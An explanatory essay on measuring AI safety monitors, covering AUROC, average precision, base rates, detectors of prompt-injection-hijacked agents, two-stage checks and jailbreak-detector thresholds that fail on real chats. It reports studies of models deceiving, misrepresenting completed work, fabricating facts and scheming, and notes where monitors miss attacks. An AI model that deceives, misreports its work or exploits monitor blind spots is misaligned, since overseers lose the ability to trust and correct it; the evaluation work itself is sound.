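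They also found the problem in a real attack, which classifies an example as training data if the model's error on it is low. On a balanced test, the attack was 60% accurate. Among the 1% of examples with the lowest error, which it rated most likely to be training data, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its recall was zero. The attack beat chance only by recognising examples that had not been in the training data.

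Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which spread out the low false-positive rates, and optionally reporting recall at a fixed false-positive rate such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Their new attack caught ten times as many members as earlier ones at low false-positive rates. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard it as the best attack at those rates among those that need only a model's outputs.

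Tehabsim and colleagues apply the argument to jailbreak detectors, recommending recall at low false-positive rates as the main measure and AUROC as a complement. The original reasoning counts an attack as successful if it exposes even 0.1% of users. That part doesn't carry over to monitoring, where a detector that catches only 0.1% of harmful conversations has failed, however confident its predictions. The reason to use the metric in monitoring is that there is so much harmless traffic that only low false-positive rates are practical.

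### The precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for the same thresholds. In the table of nine conversations, precision is 100% down to the score of 0.85, then moves up and down as it falls to 44%. Average precision summarises the curve. It is the mean of the precision values in the rows for bad conversations:

(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.83

Average precision approximates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), and many papers use the two names interchangeably. But joining distant points on the curve with straight lines can greatly inflate the area. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an example where fewer than 1% of cases are positive and a detector has one measured point, with perfect precision at 2% recall. A straight line from that point to the end of the curve gives an area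 of 0.50. The correct curve drops steeply, and its area is 0.031.

A detector that scores cases at random has an expected precision equal to the share of bad cases in the test set, at every level of recall. A classifier that flags everything has the same precision. Average precision for both equals that share, so a score of 0.5 is chance on a balanced test but far above chance on a test with 2% bad cases.

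A real detector's average precision also depends on the share of bad cases in the test set. With ten harmless conversations at each harmless score, the detector in the table keeps its AUROC of 0.80, but its average precision falls from 0.83 to 0.59. For the bell-curve detector with an AUROC of 0.95, average precision is about 0.95 on a balanced test set, 0.51 when 2% of cases are bad, and 0.13 when 0.1% are. Average precision therefore can't be compared directly between test sets with different shares of bad cases.

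Richardson and colleagues tried three ways to correct the score for class imbalance: subtracting the chance level, dividing by it, and rescaling between chance and 1. The results still changed with the class mix, because the effect of imbalance depends on the shape of each detector's curve.

### Adjusting average precision to a chosen share

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, correct each precision value before averaging. If p is the test share and π₀ is a reference share that the evaluator chooses, then

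calibrated precision = TP / (TP + k × FP), where k = p(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − p)]

The factor k scales the false alarms, FP, to the number expected if the test share were π₀. In the test with ten times as many harmless conversations, setting π₀ to the original share of 4/9 gives k = 0.1. Each false alarm then counts as a tenth of a false alarm, and average precision returns to 0.83.

Siblini and colleagues checked the formula on credit-card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. They randomly discarded legitimate transactions until fraud reached the chosen share, repeated this 1,000 times, and averaged the results. The formula's results closely matched that average.

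The choice of reference share affects which detector ranks highest. On four datasets with under 1% positive cases, calibrating to a share of 50% produced rankings closer to AUROC's than to those of ordinary average precision. Siblini and colleagues suggest using the lowest expected share for a model about to be deployed. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports calibrated average precision at reference shares of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%.

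Calibration can't make up for a test with too few harmless conversations. Adjusting the nine-conversation test to a 2% share of bad conversations gives an average precision of 0.53, nearly all of it from the two bad conversations with the highest scores. Precision stays at 100% for those two because none of the five harmless conversations scored above them, but five is far too few to establish that hardly any harmless conversations would.

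### A jailbreak detector with two very different scores

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.702 and an average precision of 0.180 for the same detector. Luo and Gowda sampled up to five replies per prompt from several small language models and counted a prompt as a successful jailbreak if any reply was harmful. More prompts succeeded as the number of replies grew, mostly by the third reply, so tests that sample one reply underestimate how often a model can fail. The number of replies also changes the share of positives in the test set, and therefore the average precision expected by chance.

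The detector was a logistic regression on the words in the replies. The scores above are for replies from DistilGPT2, an old and weakly aligned model, with three replies per prompt. The paper doesn't give the share of this model's test cases that were successful jailbreaks, but it can be estimated from their number, which was 16. Gemma, a more strongly aligned model from Google, had four, at a rate of about 0.02, which implies roughly 200 cases. If the DistilGPT2 test was the same size, its share was about 8%, or between 6% and 10% allowing for the rounding of 0.02. At 8%, the average precision of 0.180 is a little over twice what a constant classifier would get.

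The detector is weak, but the gap between its AUROC and its average precision adds little evidence of that. Luo and Gowda read the gap as a sign of moderate ranking ability but limited practical use. If the scores for positives and negatives followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.702 on a test set with 8% positives would produce an average precision of about 0.18, almost exactly the reported value. The same distributions would give a recall of only 19% at a false-positive rate of 5%, so an AUROC of 0.702 is already a poor result for a monitor.

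On Gemma, the detector's average precision was 0.051, less than a third of its value on DistilGPT2, while its AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.670. Most of the drop in average precision is due to a fall in the value expected by chance, from about 0.08 to 0.02, though Luo and Gowda take the drop as evidence that detection becomes substantially harder on better-aligned models. Neither Gemma score is reliable, because there were only four successful jailbreaks, and moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUROC by 0.25.

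The detector's weakness is clearer from the words it relied on. None of its 50 strongest signs of a jailbreak named a harm, and about a third were phrases typical of instructions, such as "here are" and "you should". It therefore flagged refusals that went on to list sources of help. The researchers searched the 16 successful jailbreaks for four such phrases, and only 3 contained any of them.

### Which to prefer when bad cases are rare

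Luo and Gowda write that they included average precision because it is particularly informative under class imbalance. They cite the two papers most often cited for this common advice, one by Davis and Goadrich and the other by Saito and Rehmsmeier.

Davis and Goadrich argue that ROC curves can look too optimistic when positive cases are rare, because a large increase in false alarms barely changes the false-positive rate. They also prove that if one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, neither is its precision-recall curve. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore rank two detectors differently only if the detectors' curves cross. In their example, with 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones, the first detector has an AUROC of 0.813 and the second 0.875. But the first has a much larger area under the precision-recall curve, 0.514 compared with 0.038, because it ranks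 over half of the positive cases near the top.

Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar reversal when they tested five existing programs that search for genes coding for microRNAs, which are small regulatory molecules. In the test data, 0.8% of the candidates were real. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, and a precision-recall area of 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a larger precision-recall area, 0.106. A laboratory that could check only a short list of candidates would do better with MiRFinder.

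These results show that AUROC can rank the wrong detector higher when only the highest scores matter, and that a detector with a good AUROC can have very low precision. They don't show that imbalance inflates AUROC. MiRFinder's AUROC was 0.992 on an easier dataset, where the negative cases were shuffled sequences, and it fell to 0.772 on the harder task with more realistic candidates.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the general advice. They prove that AUROC is 1 minus the average false-positive rate when the threshold is set at each bad case's score in turn. The area under the precision-recall curve has a similar formula, but it divides each false-positive rate by the share of all cases flagged at that threshold. That share is small at high thresholds, so false alarms with high scores count more heavily.

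In the table of nine conversations, for example, two bad conversations, at 0.60 and 0.30, each sit directly below a harmless one. Swapping either with the harmless one above it puts one more pair in the right order and raises AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85. Average precision rises from 0.83 to 0.89 for the swap at 0.60, but only to 0.85 for the swap at 0.30. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter rather than on how rare the bad cases are. They recommend AUROC when nobody knows how people will use the model or when misses are especially harmful, and the precision-recall area when false alarms are the main concern.

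They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the area under the precision-recall curve the better metric under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common mistake was to credit the claim to Davis and Goadrich, who recommend looking at precision-recall curves but never say that the area under them is the better metric.

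The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about what a single number should be used for. McDermott and colleagues' guidance doesn't quite fit a harm monitor, for which misses and false alarms are both serious. They favour AUROC when misses do serious harm because they expect the user to choose a low threshold, as in cancer screening. A monitor that may flag only 1% of harmless traffic can't use a low threshold, however serious its misses are. Its performance depends on the top of the ranking, which average precision weights more heavily than AUROC does. Recall at the permitted false-positive rate measures that performance directly and doesn't depend on the share of positives in the test set.

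When a detector covers several groups with different base rates, average precision can also favor the groups where positive cases are more common. McDermott and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the single correction that most improves the precision-recall area will be in the group with the higher base rate. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly chose the best of 15 random reorderings of the scores. Choosing by precision-recall area improved ranking in the 5% group but worsened it in the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved it in both. Tests on four real datasets gave mixed results where the groups' base rates were similar, and a mild effect in the same direction where they differed more. A company that picks a harm classifier by its pooled average precision could end up with one that works best for the users or languages where harm is most common.

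## How the base rate turns a false-positive rate into false alarms

The rarer the bad cases are, the lower a detector's false-positive rate needs to be. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that flags 1% of harmless conversations raises about 100 false alarms for each harmful conversation, and it may still miss the harmful one.

### Deriving precision

Suppose a detector screens N conversations, and a share π of them are bad. With recall R and false-positive rate F, it flags πRN bad conversations and (1 − π)FN harmless ones. N cancels out of the precision:

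precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is 2%, the detector from the first confusion table (R = 0.9, F = 0.05) has a precision of 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%, which matches the figure from counting its flags.

Dividing the correct flags by the false alarms gives the odds form of the rule:

correct flags / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × R / F

The fraction π / (1 − π) is the odds that a case is bad before the detector runs. A flag multiplies those odds by R / F.

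*StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents, shows how much R / F can vary. A language-model judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the others, a ratio of 17. A rule-based guard caught 86% but flagged 78% of the others, a ratio of 1.1. In the test set 8.1% of runs were rogue, so the judge's precision was about 60% and the guard's was 8.9%, barely better than the 8.1% from flagging every run. That base rate is just the share in the test set, although *StepShield* describes it as realistic and *PreAct-Bench* assumed a similar 8%. At a base rate of 1% the judge's precision would be 15%, and at 0.1% it would be 1.7%.

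The next table gives precision for a detector with 90% recall. The last column gives the largest false-positive rate at which at least half of the flags are correct, F = πR / (1 − π).

| Base rate | Precision at F = 5% | At F = 1% | At F = 0.1% | Largest F for a precision of one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% | 10% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% | 0.91% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47% | 0.09% |
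| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 0.009% |

For rare events, the false-positive rate has to be slightly below the base rate for half of the alarms to be real. Raising recall from 90% to 100% improves the odds that an alarm is real by only a ninth, while a stricter threshold might cut false alarms by a factor of ten.

### The argument from intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this arithmetic to software that monitors computers for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a positive test for it.

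A hypothetical small network writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects about ten records. If every ten records count as one event, there are 100,000 events a day and two are intrusions, so the base rate is 0.002%. Even if the software catches every intrusion, its false-positive rate has to be as low as 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, lowering recall from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from 67% to 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there are about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision is at most about 2%.

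A security officer in some organisations could probably investigate 102 alarms a day, but Axelsson worried that the officer would stop trying. He found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. He judged from these that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms were false. This judgement is extrapolated from other jobs, so it is less certain than the arithmetic.

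Some harm classifiers reach very low false-positive rates. Anthropic's two-stage defence against jailbreaks flagged 0.05% of all real exchanges, so its false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. At that rate, if its recall were 90%, half of its flags would be correct at a base rate of about 0.06%.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues worked out how the base rate affects detectors of hijacked AI agents. An agent that can, for example, send email or make payments is hijacked when instructions in something it reads lead it to start serving an attacker's goal. The detectors look for evidence of hijacking in the record of the agent's tool calls.

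The researchers first audited eleven evaluations of such detectors, found through targeted searches up to September 2026. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of each test set that contained both classes. No evaluation varied that share, and only four reported a measure, such as AUROC, that doesn't depend on a single threshold. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed some work, but these eleven evaluations don't show how the detectors would perform if attacks were rare.

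For their own experiment they used AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in five domains, including banking and medicine. The test pool had 831 hijacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. Each detector scored each session once, after it ended, as if an analyst were going to review the flagged sessions. For the detectors they trained, they set the threshold to catch 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data and did not adjust it afterwards. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for having a language model judge whether each action serves the user's request, and used its own decision rule.

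They then calculated precision at attack rates from 1% to 10% with the formula above. An earlier version of the study discarded hijacked sessions until the test pool reached the desired rate. That wastes data, and in one case it made the confidence interval for average precision about two and a half times as wide.

| What the detector uses | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
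|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as session length | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 | 294 |
| Behaviour and counts of each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 203 |
| Behaviour and the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 | 58 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 | 324 |
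| All the words in the session | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 1.000 | 15 |

The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would look respectable in most papers. At a 2% attack rate, 20 of every 1,000 sessions are hijacked. The detector catches about 15 of them and raises 188 false alarms, or 12.2 for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision is 0.0040, or about 250 false alarms for every true one.

A stricter threshold would give fewer false alerts, so 0.076 is partly a result of aiming for 80% recall. But the same detector's average precision, which covers every threshold, is still only 0.232 at a 2% attack rate.

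The detector that reads all the words is the exception, but its near-perfect score reflects how the benchmark was generated. Even taken at face value, zero false alarms in 825 harmless sessions is compatible with a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. At an attack rate of 0.1%, that false-positive rate would mean a precision of roughly 15%.

AlignmentCheck did better on AgentDojo, a set of recorded runs by real models. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 0.320 at a 2% attack rate. The 95% interval for that precision is wide, from 0.203 to 0.591, because there were only 392 harmless sessions. With Llama 3.3 70B, the precision was 0.096, so the decision rule may be usable with only some models.

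### The mix of harmless cases

The formula treats F as one number, but a detector has a different false-positive rate for each kind of harmless case. Of AgentDrift's 825 harmless test sessions, 225 were hard negatives. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. If h is the share of hard negatives among harmless cases, then

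F = (1 − h) × 11.8% + h × 38.7%

In the test pool, the share of hard negatives, h, was 27%, which gives the false-positive rate of about 19% in the table. At a 2% attack rate, precision is 0.117 with no hard negatives and 0.039 with only hard negatives. Precision therefore falls by a factor of three with the same detector, attacks and attack rate. Halving the attack rate to 1% would reduce it by less.

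Test-set builders can choose h freely, just as they can choose the share of attacks, but the right value for real traffic is usually unknown. If 5% of a company's harmless sessions were hard negatives, this detector's precision would be 0.107. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting the false-positive rate separately for each kind of harmless case, so that readers can apply the rates to their own mix of cases.

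The same detector flagged 21.8% of sessions in which an attack on the agent failed. The study counts these sessions as negatives but leaves them out of the precision figures above. A security team might well want to know about failed attacks, in which case flagging one isn't much of a false alarm. Researchers need to decide how to count these flags before calculating precision, because failed attacks may outnumber successful ones, as they did in the AgentDojo recordings (4,987 to 2,294).

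### Messages, conversations and users

The three quantities in the formula have to refer to the same unit. A detector that checks each message has a false-positive rate per message, but a company may act on whole conversations. If it flags a conversation whenever any message is flagged, and errors on different messages are independent, the chance of flagging a harmless conversation of n messages is

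1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages (F = 1%) and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 39% of harmless 50-message conversations. Suppose 1% of such conversations are harmful and the detector catches 90% of them. Among 1,000 conversations, it would catch nine harmful ones and flag about 391 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 2%. Calculating precision with the 1% per-message rate instead would wrongly give 48%.

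Errors within a conversation are rarely independent. The messages share a topic, a user and a vocabulary, and a detector that reads earlier messages as context may repeat its mistake at every turn. A nurse who asks about overdoses for an hour could set it off twenty times, while most users never do. If all the errors fell in the same few conversations, the rate per conversation could be as low as 1%. The true rate will usually lie between 1% and 39%, and it can only be found by running the detector on whole harmless conversations.

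Researchers often choose the same unit without discussing it. *SafeDream* (2026), a study of early jailbreak detection, gives each conversation the highest classifier score of any of its turns. AlignmentCheck flags a session if it flags any step. Under either rule, an extra turn can raise the score but never lower it, so long harmless conversations are more likely to set off a false alarm than short ones. A test on short conversations will therefore understate the false-alarm rate for long ones.

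The unit being counted also affects the workload. In Axelsson's example, the base rate is 0.002% for both single records and events of ten records, so the formula gives the same precision for both. But a false-positive rate of 0.001% means one false alarm a day if it applies to events and ten if it applies to records, with only two intrusions to find in either case.

### Where a base rate can come from

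An error in the assumed base rate causes a proportional error in the odds that a flag is correct. If the true rate is three times the assumed one, there will be three times as many correct flags per false alarm as expected.

For ordinary chatbot failures, the best figures come from developers who have labelled samples of their own traffic. Williams and colleagues had a prompted judge grade GPT-5.4's replies in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026. Besides the rates for harassment, violent wrongdoing and lying about tools given earlier, they report these:

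| Category | What the judge counted | Per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Stating something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates otherwise | 322 |
| Misrepresented work | Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without having done so | 259 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Giving uncertain or incomplete information as if it were certain or complete | 247 |
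| Hate | Abuse, demeaning content or violence aimed at protected groups | 39 |
| False background work | Telling the user that work is continuing in the background when it isn't | 8 |
| Extremism | Praise, propaganda, recruitment or help for extremist causes | 5 |

A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 23% on fabricated facts and 0.4% on extremism. A base rate measured on one model can be out of date at the next release. Lying about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. Forecasts of the base rate can also be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated before release that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected fewer in practice because of its other safeguards, but Williams and colleagues counted 63.

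Outside researchers can't sample private traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had newer models write the last reply in a sample of the conversations and compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in production. In 95% of cases, the estimate was within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to predict precision. If the estimated base rate is 0.1% and could be off by a factor of 11 either way, the same detector's precision could be anywhere from under 1% to 50%. Errors were about 37 times larger for the categories most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work.

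The base rate of deception depends as much on how the evaluator defines deception as on where the sample comes from. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning flagged about 2.1% of GPT-5's replies in representative traffic, compared with 4.8% for the earlier model o3. Some of the deceptions were minor. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, leaves intent out of its definition because evaluators can't observe it in a transcript, so an honest mistake stated too confidently can count as deception. A rate measured this way is the wrong base rate for a probe meant to detect statements the model believes to be false.

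The 2.1% is also the share of replies the monitor flagged, not the share that were deceptive. OpenAI reports that the monitor had 81% precision and 84% recall on an internal test set. If half of that test set had been deceptive, they would imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. The monitor flagged only 2.1% of real replies, so its false-positive rate on real traffic can't be much above 2.1%. Either far less than half of the test set was deceptive, or its harmless cases were harder to classify than ordinary ones. In both cases, the 81% precision may not hold in production.

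Rates from tests designed to provoke deception can't be used as the rate in production. The GPT-5 system card also reports that Apollo Research found deceptive actions in about 4% of GPT-5's runs in scenarios designed to elicit them, and warns against reading this as a production rate. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which sets software-engineering tasks that tempt a model to mislead or to help a user mislead, seven models had average deception rates of 50% on one kind of task and 64% on the other. In the labelled data of *DECOR* (2026), a method for auditing deception, 43% of samples are deceptive. Selecting real conversations by a particular trait can also distort the rate. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour.

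For scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own, there is no usable base rate. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs over five months, and that no real conversation reached the highest severity level, which covers coherent scheming. This doesn't show that scheming is rare, because the monitor isn't known to catch it. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported on their own, but it may have missed incidents that nobody noticed. Monitoring may also be getting harder. Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, writes that OpenAI acknowledges this newer model is harder to monitor through its written reasoning. Anyone who quotes a precision for a scheming detector has therefore assumed a base rate, and should show the precision at several base rates.

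### Adding a second check

A monitor with low precision can still be useful if something else examines its flags. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful, and a cheap screen with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate reads all of them. Its precision is about 8%. A slower check, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, then reads only what the screen has flagged. If the two make their errors independently, their ratios of recall to false-positive rate multiply:

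correct flags / false alarms = (1 / 999) × (0.9 / 0.01) × (0.9 / 0.05) = 1.62

Precision rises to about 62%. Recall falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because both stages must flag a harmful conversation for it to count as caught. The check has to read only 1.1% of the traffic, so it can be a person or a model that costs far more to run than the screen.

The independence assumption is the weak point, because it requires the check's 5% false-positive rate to hold for the harmless conversations that the screen flagged. Those conversations look more harmful than typical ones, and whatever caused the screen to flag them may well cause the check to flag them too. The last column of the next table therefore assumes that the check flags 40% of them, close to the rate at which the agent detector above flagged hard negatives.

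| Per million conversations | Screen alone | Screen and independent check | Screen and check with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 900 | 810 | 810 |
| Harmless, flagged | 9,990 | 500 | 3,996 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 62% | 17% |

Precision stays above one half only if the check flags no more than about 8% of the screen's false alarms. Dependence between the stages can raise recall, however. If both stages recognise the same blatant cases, the check will flag more than 90% of the harmful conversations that reach it, and combined recall could approach 0.90.

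Abbasi and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether the two AlignmentCheck versions make errors independently. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 between the two versions' flags, apparently on the AgentDojo sessions. Given each version's recall and false-positive rate there, independent errors would produce a kappa of about 0.44. So the versions share errors, even though their underlying models come from different companies. Their shared prompt may be part of the reason. Most AgentDojo sessions were hijacked, so the shared errors could be mainly misses, and the kappa doesn't show how often both versions raise the same false alarm.

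A company can measure the check's false-positive rate on the screen's false alarms directly and easily, because the screen's low precision makes false alarms easy to collect. Among 300 conversations flagged by the screen, reviewers would find about 275 harmless ones. The share of these that the check also flags is the rate to use in the formula.

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 show why a second-stage check needs testing on the harmless material that the first stage passes to it. A fast classifier decides only whether content concerns biology, and a reasoning model then judges whether it is dangerous. Nearly everything that reaches the reasoning model from harmless users is a question about biology, so the model's false-positive rate on general conversation would be irrelevant.

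### What a false alarm costs

The precision a monitor needs depends on what happens after it flags something. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors based on language models, lists needless interventions and overwhelmed human reviewers as consequences of a high false-alarm rate.

Blocking is the most demanding use, because every false alarm blocks a user who did nothing wrong. The screen in the example would block 11 harmless conversations for each harmful one. That is worth doing if stopping one harmful conversation matters more than 11 mistaken refusals. This is plausibly true of instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon but almost certainly not of mild harassment, for which the company would need the second check or a stricter threshold.

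When people review the flags, the main burden is staff time. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each flag, the screen alone creates about 540 hours of work per million conversations, compared with about 65 when an independent check is added. Low precision is manageable when there are few alerts in total. OpenAI's internal monitor produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or roughly seven a day, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing it. A team can read that many even if most are false, though Axelsson's point about lost trust still applies.

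Logging a flag for later takes very few resources, so a precision of 1% or less can be acceptable. But logging alone prevents nothing, and it leaves a company holding records that mark many innocent users as suspicious.

A company can wait for more evidence instead of acting on every flag or none. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because responding to every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes a detector useless. A chatbot company could similarly review an account only after several flags. This filters out isolated errors, but it has the same dependence problem as the second check, since a crime novelist whose chapters all trigger the detector will collect flags as fast as someone planning a crime.

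## Setting a threshold that holds on real traffic

The precision calculations so far assume that the false-positive rate is known. A developer chooses that rate when setting a threshold, but it is guaranteed only on the harmless cases used to set the threshold. On real traffic, the same threshold can produce a false-positive rate several times as high.

### From harmless cases to a fixed threshold

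A developer can set a threshold from harmless examples alone by taking the (1 − α) quantile of their scores, where α is the false-positive budget. These examples are called the calibration set.

The developer then fixes the threshold and runs the detector on harmless prompts that played no part in setting it. The share flagged is the realized false-positive rate:

realized false-positive rate = new harmless prompts scoring above the threshold / all new harmless prompts

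The developer measures recall by running the detector on attacks at the same threshold. If the developer adjusts the threshold after seeing these results, the test data become calibration data, and the rate measured on them will match the budget even if the rate in real use does not.

Some detectors can't meet a target false-positive rate exactly. Suppose a judge that grades from 0 to 10 gives 3% of harmless replies an 8 or higher and 0.4% a 9 or higher. Its threshold can be set for a false-positive rate of 3% or 0.4%, but not 1%.

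A small calibration set also leaves the false-positive rate uncertain. With 200 prompts and a budget of 1%, only two prompts score above the threshold, so a few unusual prompts determine where it falls. Even if new traffic comes from the same source, 95% of thresholds set this way will have an actual false-positive rate between about 0.3% and 3.6%. With 10,000 calibration prompts, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

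### From curated prompts to real chats

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether thresholds carry over from one kind of harmless prompt to another. They used four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored reference prompts, half of them malicious.
- GradSafe compares gradients, the adjustments to the model's weights that training on a prompt would produce.
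- HiddenDetect looks for activations associated with refusing a request.
- A linear probe learns to separate MTK's harmless and malicious reference prompts.

A text-only baseline uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a passage is according to a language model. All experiments used four small open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve published families of jailbreaks.

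The researchers first set each threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the actual false-positive rate on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
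| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity baseline | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On real conversations from WildChat, 19 of the 20 thresholds exceeded the 5% budget. With 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly raise a rate to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates were higher than that.

The small calibration set doesn't explain the problem, because equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK thresholds with lower false-positive rates. Obvious attacks among the supposedly harmless WildChat prompts don't explain it either, because removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

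MTK and the linear probe overshot the budget partly because 300 of their 800 harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts therefore get low scores, which makes the threshold too low for prompts from elsewhere. But the perplexity baseline also overshot, and it has no reference prompts, so tidy written instructions must also differ from real users' prompts in ways that affect a detector.

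The same mistake inflates recall. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught 96.5% of attacks, averaged over the twelve families. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on ToxicChat instead, the actual false-positive rate fell to 5.4% and average recall to 57.0%. For the linear probe on Vicuna, recall fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. Quoting 96.5% recall at a 5% false-positive rate would be wrong for real chats, because the Dolly threshold produces more false positives there.

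A threshold set on ToxicChat or WildChat transferred to the other collection better than a threshold set on Dolly did, though the transfer was not exact. Calibrating on real chats therefore clearly helps, but a company would still need to check the rate on its own traffic.

### A good ranking that catches few attacks

On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for the SAA attack family, but it caught only 11.4% of SAA prompts at the recalibrated threshold. AUROC can be high even when recall at the chosen threshold is low, because it averages over all false-positive rates, including those too high to use in practice. Even so, this recall is unusually low for that AUROC. It would be about 73% if the scores for attack and benign prompts followed normal distributions with equal variance.

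The SAA scores were bunched just below the threshold. As the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, recall rose from 11.4% to 100%. Among the 500 harmless prompts, false flags rose from 27 to 38, so almost nine in ten of the attacks scored in a range that contained only 11 harmless prompts. A slightly different calibration sample could therefore change the measured recall greatly.

The published SAA prompts all make the same underlying request, which might have explained the bunching, so the researchers built a set with 850 different requests in the same form. On that set, MTK's recall on Llama-2 was 11.2%, almost the same as before.

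Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure. The detector ranks the attacks above most harmless prompts, but not above the few high-scoring ones that determine the threshold. In a ranking failure, the attacks don't generally score higher than harmless prompts. The linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of only 0.586 for SAA, and HiddenDetect's was 0.090, so it ranked a harmless prompt above an SAA prompt about 91% of the time. Neither caught any SAA prompts at the 5% budget.

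The two failures need different fixes. After an operating-point failure, a developer might catch many of the missed attacks by lowering the threshold and either accepting a slightly higher false-positive rate or sending the extra flags to a second check. A ranking failure needs a different detector, because any threshold low enough to catch the attacks would flag a large share of harmless traffic. An operating-point failure isn't always a near miss, though. MTK caught only 0.2% of SAA prompts on Llama-3 despite an AUROC of 0.918, and the researchers classify this as a stable miss.

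### Why recall has to be given for each family

The next table gives MTK's recall for five of the twelve families, with thresholds set on ToxicChat for a 5% budget. AUROC is in brackets.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% (0.942) | 0.2% (0.918) | 100% (0.981) | 2.6% (0.850) |
| Zulu | 3.4% (0.902) | 75.2% (0.975) | 68.8% (0.958) | 10.8% (0.866) |
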